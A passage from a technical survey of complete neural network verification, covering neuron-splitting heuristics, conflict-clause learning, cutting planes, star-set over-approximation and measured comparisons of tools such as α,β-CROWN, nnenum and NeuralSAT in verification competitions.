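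|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 and 7 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 6 and 6 | 2 |

Splitting the first neuron greatly improves the bound on one of the two resulting subproblems but leaves the other unchanged. Splitting the second neuron instead improves both bounds slightly, which is enough to complete the proof.

Filtered smart branching, from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), corrects for this by changing the score to favour neurons that improve both parts, then computing real bounds for a short list of the highest-scoring neurons. This second step is strong branching on a few candidates. In the example, the real bounds would show that the second neuron is better. The extra bounds add little to the total time if the verifier already makes several passes over each subproblem.

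Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with both rules. On the small CIFAR-10 network, filtered smart branching cut the average number of subproblems from 509,609 to 208,018, cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds, and halved the number of timeouts. On a deeper network with easier properties, it cut the number of subproblems from 205 to 41 but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. With so few subproblems, fixed overheads and computing the extra bounds for the candidates probably took up most of the time.

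BaBSR scores each neuron as if fixing it would leave the other neurons unchanged. This is a poor assumption when many neurons in a layer respond to nearly the same combination of inputs, because fixing one can almost determine the others. Bunel and colleagues built small networks of this kind, and BaBSR was among the worst methods on them. A version that also recomputed the bounds of one layer by linear programming did better, and a mixed-integer solver did best.

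The score may also become less useful as the search goes on. On the digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR easily beat the mixed-integer solver on easy properties but lost slightly on the hardest. On a larger version with 4,804 ReLUs, it won on easy and hard properties alike. Bunel and colleagues suspect, but didn't test directly, that the estimates become unreliable after many splits. Linear programs on the larger network were so slow that the search made at most a tenth as many splits before the time limit, so it may never have reached that stage.

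### Learning which neuron to split

A fixed rule does not learn from earlier queries, although users often check many related properties of one network. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, trained a splitting rule for the Marabou verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its choices. The program receives l, u and the scores of existing rules for each unfixed neuron, along with the search depth and the number of splits so far. It then chooses which neuron to split and which of the two branches to explore first.

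Each choice incurs a penalty once the verifier has dealt with everything below it in the tree. The penalty is the number of splits made there divided by 2ᵏ - 1, the most that k unfixed neurons could require. With ten unfixed neurons, a subtree that closes after 31 splits gives a penalty of 31/1,023, or about 0.03. With 50, even a million splits give a penalty of only about a billionth. The penalty therefore hardly separates good choices from terrible ones near the root, where the program probably learns more from imitation. Consistent with this, Swisa and Katz found that learning from scratch gave no benefit, and they first trained the program to copy existing rules.

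Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the queries. The test covered the other queries on ACAS Xu networks: 170 about safety properties and 2,970 about robustness around random inputs. Timeouts count as one hour. Under every rule, Pseudo-Impact chose the first three levels of splits. It picks neurons whose earlier splits had the most effect, while Polarity picks neurons whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero.

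| Splitting rule | Safety: average time | Timeouts | Robustness: average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 693 s | 23 | 328 s | 122 |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s | 144 |
| BaBSR | 776 s | 25 | 377 s | 176 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s | 563 |

The learned rule was fastest on both sets, but it beat Polarity by only 10% on safety and 6% on robustness. At those rates, it takes about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to save as much time as the two hours spent on training. The learned rule needed more iterations of the solver's main loop than Polarity on both sets, and more than BaBSR on the safety queries, so it isn't clear that it produces smaller search trees. Swisa and Katz trained a separate program for each set of queries, and they leave transfer to other networks for future work.

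An earlier approach trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, a verifier using this network with linear programs averaged 565 subproblems, compared with 1,021 for BaBSR. *Improved Branch and Bound* reports that filtered smart branching is strongly competitive with this kind of learned rule and needs no training.

### Following a promising pattern

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses information from the search for counterexamples to choose splits. Its verifier uses nonlinear optimisation to look for the input with the worst output. It writes each unstable neuron's input as z = p - q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so p is exactly ReLU(z). The optimiser may miss the worst input, but any output it finds is a real output of the network.

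That input's activation pattern is probably similar to the worst input's. E-Globe therefore adds a term to the score from filtered smart branching: λ times the share of unstable neurons whose branches in the subproblem agree with the pattern. The term is meant to steer the search early to the part of the tree that contains the worst case, even if the tree doesn't get smaller. β-CROWN still supplies the proofs.

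The evidence for this rule comes from one difficult query. Every positive λ tested improved the bounds faster than ordinary filtered smart branching did, and λ = 0.1 was best, but the advantage became clear only after about 200 rounds of splitting. Li and colleagues class the verifier as formally incomplete because it may stop once its upper and lower bounds on the worst output are close enough, even if the property's limit lies between them.

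### Which subproblem to open next

As with star enumeration, search order matters mainly when the property is false. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every subproblem, and the tree is the same in any order as long as each split depends only on its own subproblem. The verifier can therefore bound a thousand open subproblems in one batch without wasting work.

When a property is false, the aim is to find a counterexample early. Bunel and colleagues always open the subproblem with the worst bound, which leaves the most room for a violation, and E-Globe does the same. Elsaleh and colleagues' algorithm works either depth-first or with a priority queue that puts the most promising subproblem first. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, draws on Monte Carlo tree search, which divides the search between promising subproblems and rarely visited ones.

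### Splitting compared with deciding what to merge

Choosing a neuron to split resembles query count estimation, which Kuznetsov and colleagues use to decide which program states to merge, though this comparison is an inference from how the two methods work. Their merges are exact, so a bad merge can only waste solver time, and query count estimation estimates which merges would waste the most. Branch and bound merges by over-approximation, so a bad merge loses precision. It adds little time, because bounding a subproblem takes about as long however many patterns it contains. A splitting rule therefore estimates which neuron's merge loses the most precision.

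Both estimates depend on how much the rest of the computation uses the merged value. Query count estimation counts the later branches that depend on a variable, and BaBSR multiplies the excess in a neuron's triangle by the neuron's coefficient in the output. A poor estimate of either kind slows the analysis but never makes a result wrong.

Query count estimation scans the program before running it, so its counts can't reflect information found later in the analysis. BaBSR recalculates its scores for each subproblem, because fixing one neuron changes the bounds and coefficients of others. The same neuron can therefore stay merged in one part of the tree and need splitting in another, as the second neuron of the running example does once the first is fixed to one branch.

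## How else can a verifier share work between activation patterns?

Branch and bound usually treats the two halves of a split subproblem as unrelated, so it may rediscover the same contradiction between two neurons thousands of times in different parts of the tree. Several methods avoid some of this repetition by using the analysis of one activation pattern to help analyze others.

### Conflict clauses

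In Böing and colleagues' example, neuron a has input w·i and neuron b has input -w·i, so they can never be active together. A verifier can record this as the conflict clause "a is inactive or b is inactive". A quarter of all conceivable patterns have both neurons active, so in a network of 20 neurons the clause removes 262,144 patterns. The verifier doesn't have to list them. Once it fixes a as active, the clause forces b to be inactive, so it never splits on b in that branch.

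A conflict can also depend on the property. In the running example, y is at most 2 whenever neuron 1 is inactive (z1 ≤ 0), so no input in that region violates y ≤ 2.5. The verifier can record the clause "neuron 1 is active", and the search can then ignore the many inputs that make neuron 1 inactive.

Short clauses remove more activation patterns than long ones. A clause that forbids a combination of c branches removes one pattern in 2ᶜ. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports an average c of 16 on a network with 62,464 neurons. A clause of that length blocks 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns, but that is only one in 65,536 of the network's conceivable patterns, and most of those probably never occur.

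The simplest clause lists every branch on the path to the closed subproblem. It forbids only that subproblem, so it saves nothing unless the search later restarts in a different order. To rule out other subproblems, a clause must leave out branches that the conflict didn't need. If the verifier had fixed eight unrelated neurons before trying z1 ≤ 0, the short clause "neuron 1 is active" would hold for all 256 combinations of their branches.

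Some problems have no short conflicts. The earlier sum of ten copies of the running example, with a limit of 25, is one such problem. Its search tree has 243 leaves. The bound at each leaf is just tight enough to close it, and depends on the branches chosen in all five resolved copies. A clause learned at one leaf therefore never closes another, so recording it saves no work.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong and colleagues built, manages its clauses with DPLL(T), the standard algorithm of SMT solvers. It repeats these steps:

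1. Apply the clauses. If the branches fixed so far rule out all but one option in a clause, fix the remaining option.
2. Check the fixed branches with a linear program, tighten the input ranges, and compute merged bounds on the hidden neurons and the output.
3. If no counterexample is possible, trace the conflict to the choices that caused it, add a clause and go back to an earlier choice. If there is no choice left to undo, the property holds.
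4. Otherwise, fix every neuron that the new bounds show to be stable, choose a branch for another neuron and return to step 1.

In NeuralSAT's worked example, input x1 lies between -1 and 1 and x2 between -2 and 2. The first neuron receives -0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, the second receives x1 + x2 - 1, and the output is the second neuron's value minus the first's, minus 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0. The initial merged bound on the output is 1, which is too high to prove this, so NeuralSAT assumes that the second neuron is inactive. The bound falls to -1, so any violation would require the second neuron to be active. In that case x2 must be positive, which keeps the first neuron's input at 0.5 or more, so the first neuron is active too. The output is then 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 3, which is at most -0.5, so NeuralSAT has covered all four activation patterns after one guess.

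Tracing a conflict can take the search back several choices at once. Suppose NeuralSAT has these clauses:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both active.

If NeuralSAT's third choice made neuron 5 inactive and its sixth made neuron 1 active, the clauses contradict each other. Working backwards, NeuralSAT finds that these two choices are enough to cause the contradiction. It learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", undoes the fourth, fifth and sixth choices, and immediately fixes neuron 1 as inactive.

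NeuralSAT also restarts periodically, keeping its clauses but splitting neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 hard robustness problems for colour images, allowing 30 minutes for each. Restarts raised the number solved from 38 to 58. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure what clauses contribute alone. A new splitting order might help even without clauses, though Duong and colleagues expect that benefit to be limited. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 without learning any clauses.

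#### Neurons that become stable during the search

The stability check in step 4 also shares work, because its result holds for every pattern in the subproblem, as it did for stars. It takes only about 4% of the total time on average, because NeuralSAT has already computed the bounds. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT that spends more time on this check. VeriStable picks up to 64 undecided neurons, favouring those with a bound close to zero, and tightens their ranges with a mixed-integer formula in which the current branches are fixed.

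They tested the additions on 51 hard problems with digit classifiers, allowing 15 minutes for each. Timeouts count as the full 15 minutes.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| With stability | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| With parallel search and stability | 38 | 431 s |
| With all three | 48 | 330 s |

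Finding and fixing stable neurons let the verifier solve only two more problems when used alone, but 24 more when added to parallel search. Fixing neurons makes the tree narrower, so a parallel search can cover more of it at once. The technique worked best near the top of the tree, where fixing a neuron removes the most patterns. Further down, the verifier found fewer stable neurons, so the extra solving is more likely to be wasted.

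α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems. However, the test set excluded every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

### Finding shorter clauses

A proof that a subproblem contains no counterexample can show which branches that result depends on. In Marabou, such a proof is a weighted sum of the network's equations that contradicts the bounds on its variables. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and builds a conflict clause by tracing each bound used in the contradiction back to its origin. A bound from the input set adds nothing to the clause, while a bound from a split adds that branch. If a bound came from an earlier deduction, PICID analyses the proof of that deduction in the same way.

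On properties that hold, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. On properties that fail, the ratio ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so PICID was sometimes slower. On a digit benchmark, PICID proved 209 properties and found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou proved 165 and found 36. This may be because clauses record where counterexamples can't be, and a search may find one by luck before the clauses have saved any time. PICID also changes the rule for choosing splits, so the clauses may not account for the whole difference. *DeepCDCL* (2024), another verifier that learns clauses, was also faster than Marabou in most cases, especially on properties that hold.

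A verifier that uses clauses stays exact as long as every clause is correct. But a rounding error can do more damage than in plain enumeration, because a wrong clause may remove patterns in other parts of the tree. PICID reported one false property as proved. Gaps in its written proof showed which subproblems might contain the error.

### Reusing conflicts for another property

Users often ask a series of similar questions about one network, such as how far an image can change before its label changes. Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts from each query, which are combinations of branches that the search has ruled out, and reuse them in later queries. A conflict stays valid if the network is the same and the new query's input set and unsafe output set each lie inside the old query's. Any counterexample to the new query that followed the ruled-out branches would then also be a counterexample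 to the old query, and the old search had already shown that those branches contain none.

In the running example, the clause "neuron 1 is active" came from the property y ≤ 2.5. It remains valid if the limit rises to 2.8 or the input square shrinks. It is not valid for y ≤ 1.5, because the input (1, -1) makes neuron 1 inactive and gives y = 2. The clause about w·i and -w·i depends only on the weights, so it holds for every property.

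Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. In the first, they used binary search to search for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 digit images. Each query could inherit conflicts only from queries with larger changes. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35× speedup, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185.

The second task involved 491 queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, the verifier halved its input region and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. These figures exclude 189 easier queries that needed no input splitting and so had nothing to reuse.

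The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those images, reusing conflicts reduced the average set from 849 to 844 pixels, and recording conflicts sometimes put the new method slightly behind during the first 20 seconds. Unlike PICID, Elsaleh and colleagues' method doesn't shorten its conflicts, so reuse might save more if it did.

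### Cutting planes

A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of the neurons in it. A cutting plane, or cut, can tighten the merged bound before then. It is a linear inequality that every actual solution satisfies but some points of the relaxation don't. Mixed-integer solvers depend heavily on cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that these solvers could quickly solve some problems on which the best neural network verifiers timed out, sometimes without any branching.

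Their method, GCP-CROWN, adds cuts to bound propagation. A cut may involve neurons from any layers, including the switches d that record which branch each neuron takes. The joint hull in the running example gave such an inequality, 2·h1 + 2·h2 - z1 - z2 ≤ 2. The right side minus the left is never negative, so adding half of this difference to y can't make it smaller:

y ≤ h1 + h2 + 0.5·(2 + z1 + z2 - 2·h1 - 2·h2) = 1 + x1.

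The largest possible value is 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split. The factor 0.5 is a multiplier like those in β-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN can optimise one such multiplier for each cut. GCP-CROWN works backwards through the network and adds each cut's terms when it reaches the layers they belong to.

Zhang and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver only to generate cuts, with its branching switched off. The solver runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. With these cuts, the verifier solved every problem in the oval20 benchmark in less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many properties as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

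BICCOS, introduced by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, needs no outside solver, because it derives cuts from subproblems that branch and bound has already refuted. Suppose the verifier has shown that there is no counterexample with neurons 1, 2 and 3 all active. Each switch is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so any counterexample must satisfy

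d1 + d2 + d3 ≤ 2.

As a clause, this forces nothing until two of the three neurons are active, but as a cut it immediately excludes a relaxed solution in which each switch is 0.75, because these add up to 2.25. If the refuted subproblem also had neuron 4 inactive, the cut would be d1 + d2 + d3 - d4 ≤ 2. BICCOS also tries to strengthen its cuts by dropping neurons that were unnecessary for the refutation, for the same reason that PICID shortens its clauses.

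These cuts may exclude patterns that real inputs follow, but only where the verifier has already proved the property, so the search stays complete. Every open subproblem benefits from a cut, but each cut adds terms and a multiplier to every later bound computation. This extra work is wasted if the search would have ended after a few splits anyway. Generating cuts with a mixed-integer solver can also become too slow on large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS solved benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods couldn't scale to. α,β-CROWN uses both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

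### Trying a merged set first

Star-set tools can avoid much of the work of exact enumeration by trying an over-approximation before they split. Bak proposed a version of this in 2020 under the name execution-guided over-approximation, and described the tool built on it, nnenum, in 2021. The basic procedure is:

1. Take a star in which some neurons already have fixed branches.
2. Send it through the rest of the network with fast, over-approximating sets.
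3. If the resulting outputs are safe, discard the star with all the patterns it contains.
4. If not, try a more precise set. If the most precise one also fails, split the star exactly at its next unstable neuron and repeat the procedure on both parts.

nnenum's sets include three kinds of zonotope, as well as star sets that relax each unstable neuron. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that nnenum later gained linear bounds like CROWN's. NNV, another star-set tool, first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose over-approximation, a tighter one and, where possible, exact enumeration.

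This is close to branch and bound and ends with the same three pieces in the running example, but the tool splits neurons in the order the star reaches them. All the earlier branches are therefore exact, which keeps the later bounds tight, but the tool can't start with the neuron that matters most.

The result stays exact because the tool uses the merged sets only to prove safety. Attempting such a proof saves time on average if its chance of success, multiplied by the time needed to enumerate the star, exceeds the time the attempt takes. Near the root, success would save the most time but is least likely. Bak found that a straightforward version made verification slower because over-approximation errors built up from layer to layer. nnenum therefore depends on careful optimisation.

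The gain from merging is clearest on ACAS Xu. Pure enumeration on one thread had failed on 14 instances with a huge margin. In the 2023 comparison by Duong and colleagues, nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the 15-minute limit for each. That comparison used a much faster computer, so merging probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. On large networks for colour images, nnenum solved 68 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 190.

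### Grouping regions that behave alike

Libra, which Urban and colleagues presented in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2020), checks whether a classifier's decision can depend on a sensitive input, such as a person's age. It first divides the inputs into regions, then groups the regions by activation pattern. For each region, a fast forward analysis labels every neuron as active, inactive or unknown, and this list of labels is called an abstract activation pattern. If too many neurons are unknown, Libra divides the region again, down to a minimum size.

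Libra then groups the regions that share an abstract pattern and runs a slower backward analysis once per group. This analysis works back from each possible decision to the inputs that lead to it. If two people who differ only in the sensitive input can receive different decisions, the classifier is biased for those inputs.

Suppose a verifier divides the input square of the running example into 64 equal boxes. In 48 of them, both neurons are stable, and these boxes fall into four activation patterns. The other 16 lie along the diagonals and have one unknown neuron each, which adds four more patterns. Eight backward analyses therefore cover all 64 boxes. Dividing the square into 16 boxes would also give eight patterns, so the saving grows as the boxes get smaller.

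Grouping loses no precision by itself, because the backward analysis considers both branches of every unknown neuron and Libra checks each region separately against the result. Regions that are still too complicated at the minimum size remain undecided. Grouping stops being useful when nearly every region has its own pattern, which is likely in a large network, because Libra then labels and sorts the regions but few of them can share an analysis. If many neurons are unknown, the backward analysis may have to follow exponentially many paths.

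AI2, an abstract interpreter for neural networks, can use a bounded powerset, which is a collection of sets up to a fixed number, instead of a single set. When a ReLU splits the sets, AI2 keeps the pieces apart until they exceed the limit, then joins some of them. It shares work between activation patterns only through these joins, which lose precision. A larger limit loses less precision but takes more time, since AI2 has to process every set at every layer. Even a limit of 64 is only enough to keep apart all the on/off combinations of six unstable neurons.

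The result also depends on which sets the analyser joins. Suppose a program divides by a number that can be -1, 1 or 3, and the analyser can keep only two intervals. Joining 1 and 3 gives [1, 3], which excludes zero, so the analyser can prove that the division is safe. Joining -1 and 1 instead causes the same false alarm as in the earlier sgn example.

Trace partitioning labels descriptions by the route a program took and uses the labels to decide which descriptions to keep separate. It can keep the negative case separate until after the division, however many other cases the analyser joins. A bounded powerset limits only the number of sets, so it may discard the one distinction that the proof needs. Libra also labels its regions by route, but it uses the labels to find regions that can share an analysis.

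## Which balance has worked best in measured comparisons?

Complete tools differ in much more than how they handle branches, so comparing two of them gives only indirect evidence about merging and enumeration. In 2020, plain enumeration did surprisingly well against tools that merge and split. By the 2026 competition, tools that merge and split were well ahead.

### ACAS Xu in 2020

Bak and colleagues compared the two extremes on the 180 instances of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4. One mode of the NNV tool never splits and carries a single over-approximating star set through the network. It verified 68 instances, while enumeration solved all 180. An over-approximation can't find counterexamples, and later results imply that the property fails in 45 of the 180 instances, so a fairer figure is 68 of the 135 where it holds, or about half. Merging saved little time on those 68, because enumeration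 was also quick. The biggest difference was on property 3 with network 3-3, where merging took 1.2 seconds and enumeration took 3.1.

Neurify was a stronger competitor. It bounds the outputs with an interval-based over-approximation and splits wherever the bound is too loose. The table gives times in seconds for the other ACAS Xu properties, including two parts of property 6. A dash means there is no reported time.

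| Property | Improved enumeration | Neurify | NNV, older enumeration | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, part 1 | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, part 2 | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 (false) | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| 8 (false) | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

Neurify was faster on five of the seven rows, and enumeration was faster on properties 8 and 9. ERAN, which combines zonotopes with mixed-integer solving, supported only property 9 and took 318 seconds. Its script for that property first cuts the input space into 6,300 regions, and the 318 seconds don't include the time its developers spent finding that number of regions.

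Neurify also won clearly on property 1, where the huge margin suits a coarse bound. On properties 2 to 4, enumeration was generally faster whenever it needed more than about two seconds. Shorter run times mostly reflected start-up time. The enumerator's Python script took 0.6 seconds to start, and Neurify could finish 80 instances within that time.

The result for property 9 depended on the quality of the code. The improved enumerator went through the same patterns 143 times as fast as the older one. Neurify was 32 times as fast as the older enumerator, but the improved one was more than four times as fast as Neurify, a reversal that Bak and colleagues point out. Neurify had benefited from similar work and is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, ReluVal.

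### The 2026 competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on is much broader. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got none for a timeout or "unknown", with no bonus for speed. The organisers scaled each benchmark's scores so that its best tool received 100 points, which gave a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

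Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost. Two had a GPU, and the other had 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

No entrant relied on enumeration alone. nnenum, which descends from Bak's 2020 enumerator, came closest, but it now tries merged sets before it splits. At the other extreme, SuperSimple propagates bounds and never splits. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for merged subproblems in large batches and splits those it can't decide.

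| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple used only a gradient-based search, yet found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner. How a tool handles branches therefore matters mainly when the property is true.

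Even for proofs, the gap is smaller than the totals suggest. nnenum took part in only 13 of the 24 benchmarks. On the eight where all three tools solved at least one instance, α,β-CROWN proved 1,012 properties, nnenum 585 and SuperSimple 427. On three image benchmarks from which the proposers had removed instances that simple bound propagation could prove, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 389 properties.

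Second-placed vibecheck scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and a GPU-based branch and bound. Stanley Bak, who led the 2020 work on enumeration, built it in two months with Doug Wehbe and the coding agent Claude Code. Its score suggests that a verifier benefits from having several methods available, though Ladner and colleagues don't report how many instances each method solved.

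### Where splitting helped and where it didn't

The gap between the tools varies enormously from one benchmark to another. This table shows the number of properties each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 54 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 14 |
| safenlp (sentence classification) | 30 | 418 | 262 | 161 |
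| sat_relu (logical formulas) | 2 to 100 | 50 | 3 | 31 |
| malbeware (malware classification) | about 4,000 | 121 | 79 | 120 |

On ACAS Xu and linearizenn, the merged bound alone proves a minority of the properties, and splitting settles the rest. The linearizenn networks contain an image generator followed by a controller, but they have only four inputs, so there are few directions in which to split the input set. The property requires the output to stay within a narrow band around a linear approximation, which probably explains why a single merged bound so often fails.

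nnenum and α,β-CROWN proved equally many properties on ACAS Xu, but their times could differ widely. One instance took nnenum 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN 2.3. On another, nnenum needed 1.0 second and α,β-CROWN 2.4.

On malbeware, SuperSimple completed only one fewer proof than the winner, so splitting added almost nothing. nnenum proved fewer, probably because its linear programs have a variable for each of the roughly 4,000 inputs.

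The sat_relu networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, much like the networks in the hardness proof. The part that rejects inputs strictly between 0 and 1 must bend somewhere along every input, so a formula with 50 variables leads to at least 2⁵⁰ feasible patterns. nnenum proved three of the 50 true properties. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, which use branch and bound or clause learning, proved all 50. SuperSimple's 31 proofs are somewhat suspect because all 14 of its penalties also came from this benchmark.

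Enumeration can fail even on networks with few inputs. The two-level lattice networks in another benchmark have just two inputs, but the largest has 67 million parameters. nnenum proved three of the benchmark's properties, while α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved 20.

### What extra unstable neurons cost

These benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, the generator that rewrites a network without changing its function, allows a cleaner test. Li and Nguyen (2025) describe the construction in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*.

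Take a neuron whose input z ranges from 3 to 7, so that it is always active. ReluSplitter replaces it with two neurons,

p = ReLU(z - 4.5) and q = ReLU(4.5 - z),

and adds a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(p - q + 4.5). Since p - q always equals z - 4.5, the output is still z. But the input of p now ranges from -1.5 to 2.5 and that of q from -2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable.

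The pair has four possible branch combinations, but p and q are never both active, and both are zero only at z = 4.5. An enumerator therefore has to make one extra cut through every region that spans z = 4.5, even though the network computes the same function on both sides. A merged analysis loses precision instead. At z = 4.5, the triangle relaxation lets p and q each range from 0 to about 0.94, so the reconstructed value can lie anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44. Splitting either neuron determines the branch of the other and removes this error.

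Li and Nguyen applied this to instances that the verifiers could already solve quickly. They compared each rewritten network with a control of the same size with no additional unstable neurons. The table gives the extra time caused by instability as a multiple of the original network's run time. A value of 1 means instability added as much time as the original run took.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu: mean | Median | Digit classifiers: mean | Median |
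|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 11.54 | 0.02 |
| Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 5.82 | 0.73 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.28 | 0.25 |
| nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 5.91 | 3.01 |

α,β-CROWN hardly slowed down on the typical digit instance, but it took well over 100 times as long on the worst one. nnenum slowed down substantially on the typical instance. Part of this contrast comes from fixed overhead, such as loading libraries, which takes up most of the time in short runs and hides small slowdowns. Despite its larger median slowdown, nnenum timed out on only one of the 41 rewritten digit instances, compared with three for α,β-CROWN, 13 for Marabou and none for NeuralSAT.

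On larger convolutional networks, 55 rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran them with a limit of 20 minutes, ten times the limit for the original instances, and only seven were solved.

In the competition, the relusplitter benchmark contained 20 original instances and 100 rewritten ones. The published results don't label them, but the instances come in groups of six and the first in each group is usually the easiest, which suggests that it is the original. Sixteen of the groups concern true properties. On that reading, the tools proved the following numbers:

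| Tool | Original networks (of 16) | Rewritten networks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 80 |
| vibecheck | 16 | 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 68 |
| PyRAT | 16 | 54 |
| Bright | 15 | 43 |
| SuperSimple | 13 | 15 |

The loss of precision is clearest in SuperSimple because it can't recover by splitting. The other tools can, but splitting takes time. In one group, PyRAT took 1.8 seconds for the apparent original and 39 seconds for one of the rewritten networks, and timed out on another. α,β-CROWN took just under a second for all six.

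ReluSplitter adds unstable neurons in matched pairs, and a joint relaxation of a pair recovers the equation p - q = z - 4.5 exactly. Neurons that become unstable through ordinary training don't have such a simple relation to exploit, so these figures don't show how much unstable neurons hinder verification in general.

### What else differed between the tools

The winner had at least one hardware advantage, because α,β-CROWN and vibecheck used a GPU, while nnenum and SuperSimple ran on the machine without one. The machines cost the same, so the comparison is fair for someone choosing a tool on a fixed budget. It is less fair as a test of algorithms, particularly for SuperSimple, whose bound propagation would also run well on a GPU.

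Time limits also affect the results. ACAS Xu instances had 116 seconds each, compared with ten minutes in the 2020 experiments, and safenlp instances had 20 seconds. A short limit hurts a method that makes slow but steady progress, such as enumeration, more than one that usually either succeeds quickly or doesn't succeed at all.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the totals. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Without those seven, α,β-CROWN's total falls from 1,982 proofs to 1,251, while nnenum's falls from 683 to 661. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still leads, but nnenum has about half as many proofs instead of about a third.

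Penalties changed the ranking more than any of the factors above. On safenlp, nnenum answered 841 instances correctly but received 54 penalties, which left it with 310 of a possible 10,800 points. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the same benchmark and scored no points. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples together with wrong results, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that the tools reported false properties as proven.

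Some false proofs could also go unnoticed, because the rules let a claimed proof stand unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and α,β-CROWN for 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the competition had no way to check the proofs. *SoundnessBench* describes this lack of known answers as a general weakness of hard benchmarks and supplies instances designed to expose false proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs networks whose robustness is known in advance, which uncovered problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

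### Where the hybrids still run out of time

α,β-CROWN timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 runs on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP to be provably robust. These timeouts are the clearest evidence of the winning approach's current limits. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 35 days of computing time.

The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the highest possible certified accuracy, which would be reached if every undecided image were robust.

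| Images and allowed change | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
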